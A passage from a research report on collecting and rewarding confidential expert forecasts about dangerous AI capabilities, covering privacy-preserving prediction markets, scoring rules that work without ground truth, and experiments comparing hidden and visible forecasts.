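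Suppose 100 experts may each buy or sell one contract. The sponsor wants the noise to shift the price by no more than 5 points with 95% probability, and sets ε to 1. Then α and γ are both 0.05, log₂ 100 rounds up to 7, and ln 4,000 is 8.29. The permitted sensitivity is 0.05 / (5.66 × 7 × 8.29), or about 0.00015. With that sensitivity, at least 6,600 trades would be needed to move the price across its whole range. If all 100 experts bought, they would move the price from 50% to only about 51.5%.

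If each contract paid $1,000 instead of $1, the experts would have a better reason to take part, but 100 purchases would still move the price by the same 1.5 points. If the event then happened, the sponsor would owe them about $44,000 after fees. Adding traders helps, but slowly, because a larger T also lowers the permitted sensitivity. With these settings, it would take about 23,000 traders with one contract each to move the price across its whole range.

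The formula gives a price sensitivity that is sure to work, not the highest that would, but a sponsor couldn't set it much higher. After 100 trades, the noise in the total is typically about 34 contracts. Suppose the price were sensitive enough for 100 purchases to raise it from 50% to 90%. If the experts split evenly, the price should be 50%, but the noise would typically move it as far as 32% or 68%. The fee needed to meet the proof's requirement would be about 72 cents on a $1 contract.

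Growing the market in stages doesn't help a small panel either. With the same settings and Hanson's market maker, the first stage would take more than 20 million traders, according to the constants in the proof. Those constants are generous, but a panel of 100 would never finish it.

The market contains more information than its price suggests. Anyone who knows the sensitivity can convert 51.5% into about 100 net purchases, give or take 34, and conclude that most of the experts expect the event. At this size the market is a noisy vote, which a sponsor could hold more cheaply as a poll.

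### Attempts to reduce the noise

Publishing a noisy running total of trades is an example of private continual counting, a problem on which computer scientists have made progress since 2018. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026) cuts the squared error to one twenty-fifth of the binary tree's, which makes the typical noise about five times smaller. If a prediction market got the full benefit, the 100 experts could move the price from 50% to about 58%.

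A much larger improvement is unlikely. Harrison and Leeman (2026) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that as the number of trades grows, no method can beat the binary tree by more than a constant factor, even if it is given every trade in advance. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) gives a separate proof.

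The operator needs much less noise if it publishes less often. If it published only the final total of the 100 trades, typical noise of about 3 contracts would give the same protection as 34. An auction that sets one price has this advantage. *Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact* (Diana, Elzayn and colleagues, 2020) describes a private version of the sealed call auction. The operator chooses the price at random, strongly favouring prices at which many trades can take place, and then picks who gets to trade partly by chance. The numbers of buyers and sellers it picks don't quite match, so it has to take the other side of the unmatched trades itself. If the numbers always matched, traders who pooled what they knew could work out what somebody else had done.

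This auction is accurate only when many contracts can trade. In the auction described earlier, 400 contracts could trade at 30 cents and 250 at 20 cents. If the operator uses an ε of 1 to choose the price, the rule picks 30 cents almost every time. For a small panel that could make 0, 3, 4 and 2 trades at 10, 20, 30 and 40 cents, the same rule picks 30 cents only 47% of the time, 20 cents 29% of the time and 40 cents 17% of the time. The privacy guarantee also covers each contract separately, so it is weaker for an expert who trades many, and repeating the auction weakens it further.

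### Hiding both the contributor and the forecast

These mechanisms can protect a whistleblower, but an attacker can still read the forecast. If each person can trade only one contract, the noise hides the effect on the price when an insider trades after watching a new model succeed. But once many people have heard the same news and traded on it, the price will show it.

Adding noise to a price that only the sponsor sees would protect the experts from the sponsor as well. Arote and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits only what the output reveals, so the noise does not hide bets from whoever runs the market. The independent computers described earlier would therefore have to combine the answers and add the noise before sending the average to the sponsor. Without the noise, the sponsor could still work out a newcomer's answer from the change in the average.

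With thirty experts and an ε of 1, a single noisy average would be off by 3.3 points on average, which is tolerable for a forecast of 50% but not for one of 5%. The sponsor could reduce the error to about 0.7 points by accepting only answers between 0% and 20%, but then an expert who believed 60% could answer at most 20%.

Extremizing magnifies the noise along with the evidence. Suppose the sponsor accepts answers from 1% to 50% and moves the average log-odds five times as far from the starting estimate. A forecast that should be 20% would then typically come out as low as 10% or as high as 35%. Frequent updates also require more noise. If the sponsor wanted a forecast every month and an ε of 1 for the whole year, the simplest method would need twelve times as much noise each month, so a plain average would be off by about 40 percentage points.

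The most serious drawback is that the privacy guarantee limits how much any one person's answer can change the result. If one of the thirty experts sees a model succeed and raises her answer from 5% to 95%, the average rises by 3 points, which is less than the typical noise, so the agency would miss the warning it most needs. To get that warning, the agency has to let her report what she saw directly to someone who will keep her name confidential.

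## Paying for accuracy when the outcome is secret or never observed

Nearly every payment described so far depends on somebody finding out whether the event happened. With dangerous AI capabilities, that may be impossible. The answer may be in one company's confidential test results. If the authorities prevent an attack, nobody learns whether it would have worked. A question such as "If the developer releases this system without safeguards, will somebody misuse it?" can't be answered if the developer keeps the safeguards.

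Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when a forecast might never be scored, so that possibility doesn't in itself encourage misreporting. But if the forecast is scored only after a release without safeguards, and the chance of such a release is 10%, accuracy is worth only a tenth as much to the expert.

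The sponsor can also mistake a conditional forecast for an estimate of what a decision would cause. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasters who expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments impose such rules when many people are dying. Experts might similarly expect little misuse after a release without safeguards, because a developer would drop the safeguards only if it had tested the system and found it harmless.

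A catastrophe creates a different problem, because money is worth little afterwards. Under the rule that pays $1,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score, an expert who cares only about what she is paid if no catastrophe happens does best by reporting 0%, whatever she believes. The sponsor can correct this by paying part of the money in advance. An expert who reports 5% would receive $97.50 immediately, which is what the rule would have paid her after a catastrophe, and another $900 if the catastrophe doesn't happen. She then expects to earn most by reporting her real belief, provided she can spend the first payment before any catastrophe.

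If nobody will ever know the outcome, the sponsor can only compare experts' answers with one another. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for doing this and does not yet recommend any for use in policy, because the experimental evidence is weak and most people can't understand how the payments work.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

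score = ln(s/ȳ) + x ln(p/x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

Here s is the share of people who gave the same answer as she did, and ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for that answer. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The other two terms reward her for accurately predicting the share of "yes" answers, where x is the actual share and p is her prediction.

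Suppose many experts each try an AI system on a task. If the system is capable, 60% of them will succeed, and if it isn't, 20% will wrongly think they have. Before trying it, they consider the two possibilities equally likely. An expert who thinks they succeeded should expect 50% of the others to answer "yes", and one who thinks they failed should expect 33%. If the system is capable, 60% answer "yes" although the average prediction was only about 43%, so the first term of the score for "yes" is 0.34. Allowing for the chance that the system isn't capable, an expert who thinks they succeeded expects this term to be 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no".

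Honesty is an expert's best strategy only if everyone else is honest, all the experts start from the same beliefs, and the group is large. The scheme also needs fixed categories, so experts would have to choose a range instead of stating a probability. With thirty experts and seven ranges, some ranges would contain one answer or none. In a survey of energy experts that Lehmann describes, forecasts that oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% received high scores, while forecasts of 26–50% received a negative score, a pattern that no sensible measure of accuracy would produce.

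Most experiments have tested the effect of telling people that honesty pays, not the formula itself. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for heads and high numbers. People cheated less when told that an algorithm could detect truthful answers. Leslie John and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, and those told that the scheme rewarded truth admitted to slightly more of them. The same promise might get a sponsor franker answers from staff at AI companies. But the promise is true only if the other respondents are honest too, and experts who looked up the formula would find that out.

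### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, asks for the answer alone. The operator pays each person according to how her answer compares with that of a randomly chosen colleague. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, used these payments in one version:

| Her answer | If the colleague answers "yes" | If the colleague answers "no" |
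|---|---|---|
| Yes | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| No | $0.30 | $1.20 |

With these payments, she should answer "yes" if she thinks there is more than a 48% chance that her colleague will. In the example of the AI system, an expert who succeeds expects a "yes" from her colleague half the time, so she earns 80 cents on average by answering "yes" and 75 cents by answering "no". One who fails earns 90 cents by answering "no" and 57 cents by answering "yes".

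The operator has to know what the experts believed beforehand. If they had initially thought there was a 5% chance that the system was capable, an expert who succeeded would expect only 25% of her colleagues to answer "yes". Under the same payment table, she would then expect to earn more by answering "no", which would hide the evidence the sponsor wanted.

The experts can also earn more by ignoring the evidence. Honest answers earn them about 86 cents on average, but if they all answer "yes" whatever they found, they get $1.50 each. Gao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 online workers to test whether people would do this. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds of a game in which each player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which kind it was. Players could see a summary of earlier reports but couldn't talk to one another. When giving the same answer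 paid more than honesty, most players ended up coordinating on answers that revealed nothing. Other payment rules made uniform answers unattractive, but players still didn't become honest. Most people whose pay didn't depend on their answers told the truth.

This experiment is a somewhat unfair test of peer prediction, because telling the truth took no effort and players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Lehmann describes a later test of a related scheme in which people guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do an unpaid task to get another clue. Those paid for matching others' answers did more of this work than those on a flat fee, but less than those paid for being right. Paying people to match others' answers can therefore encourage research. But a panel of AI specialists who know one another could agree on an answer far more easily than strangers in an online game.

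Even without collusion, the related method of paying people when their answers match discourages them from using knowledge that others lack. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid if she labels it "lynx", because the other person labeling it probably doesn't know the species.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid this by making the other group highly skilled. The organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median:

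payment = A − B(r − m)²

Here r is her report, m is the other team's median, and A and B are amounts the sponsor chooses. If she expects the other team to work hard and reach the best available estimate, her own best estimate is also her best guess at their median.

That reasoning fails for an insider. Suppose A and B are both $1,000, and an employee who has watched an unreleased model succeed believes an event has a 60% chance of happening. She expects the other team, which knows nothing about the model, to settle on 10%. She therefore expects to receive $750 if she reports 60% and $1,000 if she reports 10%. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If she cared equally about the truth and the prize, she would report 35%.

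Their remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With 15 people, it is 21%. But people outside the company are unlikely to come across a confidential result, and if a forecaster who knows the result tells her whole team, she spreads the secret without changing the other team's median.

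Karger and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten short-term quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They told 423 participants that the most accurate would win $100 (ordinary scoring), and 428 that the prize would go to those closest to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments (reciprocal scoring). The other 433 could win only by lottery. Median errors, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, were −0.53 under ordinary scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group (lower is better). Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which covered participants' whole range of estimates.

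This is the best experimental result for any of these methods, but the participants were amateurs predicting people who probably knew more than they did, whereas an AI company's employee would often be predicting people who know less.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000 compared with an actual figure of just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

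Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams, which would be harder in a field where many specialists know one another.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles on a late participant's forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a new one. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows she is last until it is too late to exploit her position. The last few participants receive a flat fee. The operator pays everyone else

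payment = b × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

where q₀ is the forecast she found, q is the one she left and r is the final one. This is Hanson's market maker with contracts that pay r dollars instead of $1 or nothing. If b is $100 and she raises the forecast from 50% to 80%, she makes $33 if the final forecast is 90% and loses $64 if it is 20%. If everyone simply repeats the same number, only the first person to state it can earn anything.

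Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a participant does best by reporting honestly if the others are honest, everyone starts from the same beliefs, their evidence is independent, and enough people with new evidence follow each scored participant. If too few follow, a participant can profit by pretending to have stronger evidence than she has, because the people after her will believe her.

On a question about a rare event, an insider could earn more by lying unless many others forecast after her. Suppose the market opens at 5%, and she runs a test that is right 95% of the time. A positive result would justify a forecast of 50%, and a negative one 0.3%. The result is negative, and reporting 0.3% earns her about $4 on average. If she reports 50% instead, and five colleagues follow with tests that are right only 60% of the time, the final forecast will average about 41% and she can expect $58.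 About two dozen such colleagues would have to follow her before honesty paid better. If the last 24 participants get a flat fee, and the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing after each forecast, each participant has only a 44% chance that her forecast will affect her pay.

The design also requires participants to see one another's forecasts, so it can't be used if only the sponsor may see the price. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also raises the concern that the market would be hard to open to anyone who wants to join, because the last participant has so much power. One person with several accounts would have a better chance of being last.

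The 2023 paper contains no experiment, but others have tested simpler "self-resolving" markets, which settle at their own closing price. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that such markets were practically as accurate as ordinary ones. According to Lehmann, the participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and so many failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate than an ordinary market, but on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

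Two newer proposals ask participants for evidence as well as forecasts. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market that settles on the evidence people submit. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes one where participants share what they know in a chat, and a random draw with odds set by the final price picks the winners. Either might draw out more private knowledge than forecasts alone, but a chat full of experts' evidence about dangerous AI capabilities would be much more dangerous than a price.

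### Checking answers in secret

When someone does know the outcome, the sponsor can keep it secret and still use an ordinary scoring rule. A cleared auditor could read the developer's test result, calculate each expert's score and arrange the payments. The employee who believes the probability is 60% when everyone else says 10% then expects $760 for reporting 60% and $510 for reporting 10%. She expects to earn $250 more by reporting honestly, whereas under reciprocal scoring she expected to earn $250 less. A small group also couldn't profit by agreeing on an answer, because the payments would depend on the test result.

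Experts have to trust an auditor whose decisions they can't check. The auditor could give them some assurance by publishing a hash of each outcome combined with a long random number before paying, then revealing both once the outcome is no longer sensitive. Anyone could then confirm that the auditor hadn't changed the outcome. Without the random number, people could work out the outcome early by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matched.

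If properly testing each capability is expensive, the sponsor can collect forecasts on ten capabilities, pick one at random to test, and multiply the payment for that one by ten. On average, experts then earn as much for accuracy as if the sponsor had tested all ten. The choice has to be random, because if the sponsor tested only the capabilities with high forecasts, an expert could avoid a check by reporting a low number.

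Questions about secret checks can also replace some questions that would never be answered. Evaluators may never find out whether a prevented attack would have succeeded, but they can test whether the AI system could have helped with it. No such test exists for forecasts several decades ahead. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores for such questions.

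### Keeping the payments from revealing the answer

As explained earlier, an expert can work out the outcome from an exact Brier-score payment. A payment for agreement with others can reveal their forecasts. In the reciprocal-scoring example, an expert who reports 60% and is paid $750 can infer that the other team's median was 10%. In a self-resolving market, a participant can calculate the final forecast from her earnings.

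One remedy is to pay a single sum for a bundle of questions, but the exact total can still reveal information about the outcomes. Suppose an expert answers twenty questions worth up to $50 each, reporting 5% on ten of them and 10% on the other ten. If nothing happens, she earns $993.75. If one event happens, she earns $45 less if she put it at 5% and $40 less if she put it at 10%. Anyone who sees the exact total can therefore tell which group the event was in, and could identify the event itself if she had given every question a different probability.

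The sponsor can blur the total by rounding it at random. For example, it could turn $948.75 into $900 with a 51.25% chance and $1,000 with a 48.75% chance. The forecaster's average payment would stay the same, so honest forecasts would still earn her the most on average. Bundling works only if she can't find out the other nineteen outcomes, since otherwise she could subtract the payments for them from the total. Bundling also weakens motivation, because she never learns which forecasts were good and so can't improve.

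Another remedy is to delay all payments until the outcome is no longer sensitive. The payment date must be the same whatever the outcome, or a delay will suggest a "yes". The wait could be years for a lasting AI capability. If an expert can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $1,000 paid in five years is worth $784 to her now, so the sponsor would have to promise about $1,276 to match the incentive of $1,000 paid today. She may also doubt that the programme will still exist by then.

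The third remedy is a lottery. The sponsor offers a $1,000 prize and sets each expert's chance of winning at 45%, plus ten percentage points multiplied by one minus her Brier score. A more accurate forecast raises her chance, so she still does best by reporting her true estimate, but the chance always stays between 45% and 55%. An expert who reported 5% should raise her estimate that the event happened to only 5.9% if she loses, and lower it to 4.2% if she wins. If thirty such experts shared their results, they would typically count 16 or 17 winners if the event hadn't happened and 14 if it had. Luck usually shifts the count by about three, so they would still be unsure whether it had happened.

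This protection is expensive because most of the money no longer depends on accuracy. An expert who believes 5% loses only 25 cents on average by reporting 10%, compared with $2.50 in the sealed poll. To restore the full incentive, the sponsor would have to raise the prize to $10,000, and paying thirty experts would then cost about $164,000 per question instead of $28,600.

*Predicting experimental results*, by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, gives some idea of how people respond to such payments. It covers an experiment in which online workers did a tedious typing task under different pay schemes. Those paid a few weeks later worked almost as hard as those paid promptly, while those offered a small chance of a larger sum did somewhat less. Neither result shows how a specialist would respond to a five-year wait, or to a lottery she could easily lose after making an excellent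 forecast.

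## Controlled experiments on hidden and visible forecasts

According to economic theory, hiding the price from experts could make their forecasts better or worse. Researchers have tested this on student traders, amateur forecasters and financial analysts by varying how much each person could see of the others' views. In the most direct laboratory comparison, an open market was much more accurate than a sealed auction. In a field experiment on company earnings, hiding the running average of forecasts made the final average slightly more accurate. The results probably differ because a few people in the laboratory had most of the information, and because the researchers combined people's judgments in different ways.

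### An open market against a sealed auction

In *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) asked 144 students in Innsbruck to value four jars of coins, each worth between €22 and €29. The students worked in groups of eight, and each handled the jar for 15 seconds. Two members of the group learned nothing more, two learned how many one-euro coins the jar held, two learned the numbers of one-euro and 20-cent coins, and two learned the numbers of one-euro, 20-cent and five-cent coins. The last pair knew the value of everything except the one-cent coins, which were never worth more than €1.26. Everyone wrote down an estimate, and the group then traded virtual jars for three minutes.

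Half the sessions used a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell and can watch the price move. The other half used a sealed call auction, which sets a single price at the end. The paper measures errors in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the average errors in the first round of trading for each jar were about

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Open market, midpoint of the best offers at the close | 4% too low |
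| Open market, average price | 7% too low |
| Median of the written estimates | 15% too low |
| Sealed auction | 15% too low |
| Average of the written estimates | 19% too low |

Most students guessed too low, so averaging their estimates couldn't cancel out the errors. Only the best-informed pair came close to the right value, and a plain average counts their guesses as just two of eight. In the open market, the pair could keep buying until the price approached what they knew the jar was worth, and they made about 3% more than the others by trading. The sealed auction price improved only slightly with practice and was still about 12% too low by the third auction of the same jar.

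The experiment was small, with only nine groups for each type of auction, and its statistical tests treat a group's results on different jars as independent, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. But information was spread unevenly among the students, as it would be on a panel where one or two people have worked with an unreleased model. If the sponsor of a sealed poll knew who those people were, it could do better than the plain average, since the best-informed students' own estimates were close to the truth.

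The sealed auction price was about as inaccurate as the median estimate, which suggests that traders learned little from one another. *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices* describes experiments on how well people use prices to infer what evidence others have. Traders who saw the price before placing orders drew roughly the right conclusions from it, but those who had to place orders for hypothetical prices largely ignored what they could have inferred from them. A sealed auction may therefore produce little more information than a poll while requiring more work from everyone involved.

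A call auction could also show a provisional price before the deadline and let traders revise their orders. Palan and colleagues did not test that version, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would close.

### Hiding completed trades

Two other laboratory studies kept a market open but varied how much of the trading people could see. In *Market Transparency*, Bloomfield and O'Hara (1999) found that publishing completed trades made prices more accurate, but publishing dealers' quotes (the prices at which they currently offered to buy and sell) had no discernible effect.

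When trades were published, dealers also opened with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and informed traders earned less. A sponsor that hides trades could therefore expect a less accurate price but higher earnings for informed traders. Those higher earnings matter most when people have to decide whether to do research at all.

*The Bright Side of Dark Markets* (Halim, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) let traders choose whether to buy information about an asset before trading it. In some sessions they had only an open exchange, and in others they could also use a dark pool, which hides orders. When the information was precise, adding the dark pool led traders to acquire more of it. Modest use of the dark pool also helped the market combine what traders knew, although the benefit did not keep growing as more trading moved there. This fits the theory that people do more research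 when others can't copy the results. But unlike a market whose price only the sponsor can see, these sessions still had an open exchange that published a price, and traders with the strongest information used that exchange relatively more.

### Betting pools with live odds

In parimutuel betting, the system racetracks use, all the stakes go into one pot and the people who backed the winner split it. The share of bets on each outcome serves as the forecast. *Parimutuel Betting Markets as Information Aggregation Devises* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 1997; journal version 2003) tested whether these forecasts combine what the bettors know.

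In the harder of the two tasks, a computer picked one of six letters, and each bettor privately drew three letters as clues. Each draw showed the correct letter a third of the time and each wrong letter two-fifteenths of the time. A bettor using only her own three clues could pick the correct letter about 38% of the time.

The odds combined some of the bettors' information, but because people could see the odds change, they had reasons to hide what they knew. Some bluffed, and many waited until the last seconds to bet. The odds also overstated the chances of unlikely letters. In the harder task, the results looked more like those of bettors using only their own clues than of bettors who had learned everything they could from the odds, which seemed odd because information had plainly spread. Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, had to repeat the experiment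 because the original data were lost. They concluded that the puzzle came from analysing whole groups instead of individual bettors.

In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2007), Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the waiting and bluffing. They raised the ticket price every second, from 90 units to 210 over two minutes. In some rounds they also closed the betting, published the odds without revealing the winner, and opened a second pool on the same letter. Both changes improved accuracy, and the bias towards unlikely letters disappeared.

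Over 132 rounds, the letter with the most bets won 69% of the time. That is far better than one bettor could do alone, but someone who saw ten bettors' clues would have been right well over 80% of the time.

Bettors could see the odds in every version, so these experiments can't show what would happen if the odds were hidden. They show that visible odds give people a reason to delay betting. They also suggest collecting forecasts in two rounds and showing participants the combined result in between. A sponsor that wanted complete secrecy would have to stop after the first round and would lose whatever the second round adds.

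Asking bettors to state their beliefs can also improve accuracy, and it requires no disclosure. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, groups of eight placed bets in turn. The odds were more accurate when the bettors also had to state the probabilities they believed, and were paid for doing so accurately. Having other people watch the betting and state their own beliefs did not have this effect.

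### Four methods in groups of three

A panel on a specialised question may be too small for a market to work well. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared four methods in groups of only three Caltech students. In the simple task, the computer picked one of two biased coins, which landed heads 20% and 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips, and the group had to forecast the next one. In the complex task, the group forecast three related coins together, which gave eight possible results.

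The four methods were a double auction, a betting pool, Hanson's market maker and an iterated poll. In the poll, each student gave a probability for every result, saw the group's average and answered again, five times in all. Everyone's pay depended on the accuracy of the final average, so nobody could gain by misleading the others.

The researchers measured how far each group's forecast was from the one that somebody with all the clues would have made:

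| Method | Average error, two results | Average error, eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Hanson's market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The double auction and the poll did equally well on the simple task, but the double auction was by far the worst on the complex one. Three traders couldn't keep eight contracts accurately priced at once, and nearly half of all trades were in the two busiest contracts. On the complex task, the poll's lead over the double auction was too large to be luck, though its lead over Hanson's market maker was small enough to be. The version published in 2010, *Prediction Markets*, also concludes that the poll did better when information was complex.

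Healy and colleagues also counted students who first moved the forecast away from the truth and later moved it back, a sign of bluffing. They found 14 in the double auction, 12 in the betting pool, 5 with Hanson's market maker and 3 in the poll.

Students in the poll saw the group's average four times before their last answer, so it was a members-only aggregate. The poll also differed from the double auction in how it paid people and combined their answers. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it does not show that sealed forecasting works better.

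The payment rule would probably work less well in a larger group. In a group of three, a student who changes her answer by 30 points moves the average by 10. On a panel of thirty she would move it by one point, so she would have little reason to spend money on research.

Even the poll wasn't very accurate. In the complex task, it beat a forecast based only on the rules of the game, without seeing any flips, in just 31% of rounds, and the double auction never beat that forecast.

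### Hiding other people's estimates

Psychologists and sociologists have studied the same question without markets, usually by asking people to estimate a quantity and showing some of them others' answers. In the best-known cautionary study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had students in Zurich answer the same factual questions several times. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the average didn't become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

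Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on who influences whom. People in their online experiment gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of their contacts and revised their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because people with good first estimates tended to revise less. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right.

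Whether people answer before or after seeing others' choices also matters. In both experiments, everyone answered alone first. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt (2021) had people choose between two answers one after another, with or without a count of earlier choices. People who saw the count were more often right individually, but their majority was more often wrong, because later people copied the mistakes of the first few. Long sequences eventually recovered from a bad start on easy questions but not on hard ones.

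In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, participants saw either the crowd's cumulative answer, the three most recent answers, the answers of the three most confident people, or nothing before giving their own answer. Seeing a few individual answers made little difference to the crowd's accuracy, but seeing the cumulative answer led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. This counts against open and members-only prices, because both display a running aggregate.

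*Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) draws simple advice for managers from earlier research: ask people for independent estimates, let them discuss the question as equals, and use the opinion the group then reaches. A sponsor that wanted to keep its forecast secret could take only the first step, since discussion would spread the experts' evidence.

### The Estimize experiment

The strongest test of hiding an aggregate took place on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings per share. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied a group of users, about a third of whom were financial analysts. The rest included students and people working in other industries. Before forecasting, a user could open a page showing the site's current average and each user's forecast.

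Da and Huang first used the site's records to compare users who had chosen to view the page for more than five seconds before forecasting with those who hadn't. They averaged each group's forecasts separately. The average from users who hadn't looked was more accurate for 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements. But people with little information of their own might be more likely to look, so this comparison alone couldn't show that looking caused the difference.

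In 2015 the site therefore let the researchers hide the page from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. They paired each of these "blind" forecasts with the forecast closest in time from someone who could see the page. Across 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each, the blind average was more accurate in 62, although individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share.

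Hiding forecasts can make individuals less accurate but their average more accurate. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share and, on their own evidence, Ana would forecast $0.80, Ben $1.10 and Chloe $1.20. If they can't see one another's forecasts, their average is $1.033. If they forecast in turn and each moves halfway towards the average so far, Ana still says $0.80, but Ben says $0.95 and Chloe about $1.04, so their average is about $0.93.

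| | Average individual error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts hidden | 16.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Forecasts visible | 9.6 cents | 7.1 cents |

Ben and Chloe each improve by moving towards Ana's forecast, but the average now counts Ana's mistake three times. Da and Huang express the same point as an identity. If f is an individual forecast, c the average of all n forecasts and z the true value, then

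(c − z)² = (1/n) Σ(f − z)² − (1/n) Σ(f − c)²

The first term on the right is the individuals' average squared error, and the second measures how much they disagree. Seeing the page reduced both, but reduced disagreement more. The users whose forecasts attracted the most attention influenced others especially strongly, although they were no more accurate. A panel that includes one famous specialist may have the same problem.

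The benefit of hiding the page was small and less certain than Da and Huang suggest. They report a probability below 0.01% that luck would produce 62 wins out of 103. A simple sign test, which treats each announcement as a coin toss, gives about 2%.

A pilot on 13 of the stocks also let blind users see the page immediately afterwards and revise their forecasts. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But most of the ten differences were tiny. For Apple, the original average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised average by 7.45. For the drug company Gilead, the original average was nearly three cents worse, which offset the gains on the other stocks. Over the 13 stocks, both averages missed by a mean of 22.9 cents, so hiding the page didn't reduce the error overall.

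Estimize was convinced by the results, and from November 2015 it hid other people's forecasts until a user had submitted their own. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the following year. This before-and-after comparison is less reliable than the random assignment because other things may have changed too. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the rate rose only from 62% to 67%, which could easily be luck.

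Blind users could also see Wall Street's average forecast, whereas experts asked about an AI capability in a sealed poll may have no comparable benchmark. Da and Huang also combined forecasts by plain averaging, which made copying harmful. A market price is set by the latest trade, not by averaging all past trades. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had been moving a price, the final figure would have been Chloe's $1.04, which is about as accurate as the hidden average. The Estimize result is therefore a good argument for sealing a poll, but weak evidence on whether to hide the price in a market.

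AI forecasters seem to behave similarly. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast real events, then showed them the median human forecast and let them revise. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts produced even better accuracy. Both models are long out of date, and current ones might make better use of the human forecast. A sponsor that uses AI systems as panel members should still collect their answers before showing them anyone else's.

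### Polls and markets in the Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament in the early 2010s that included the longest experiment comparing polls with markets. The Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to different ways of forecasting. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the results for 261 events over two seasons.

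Participants saw different information depending on their group. People in the markets saw prices and other traders' offers. In the polls, some people worked independently and others belonged to teams. According to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members who worked on forecasts together. Teammates could share arguments as well as numbers.

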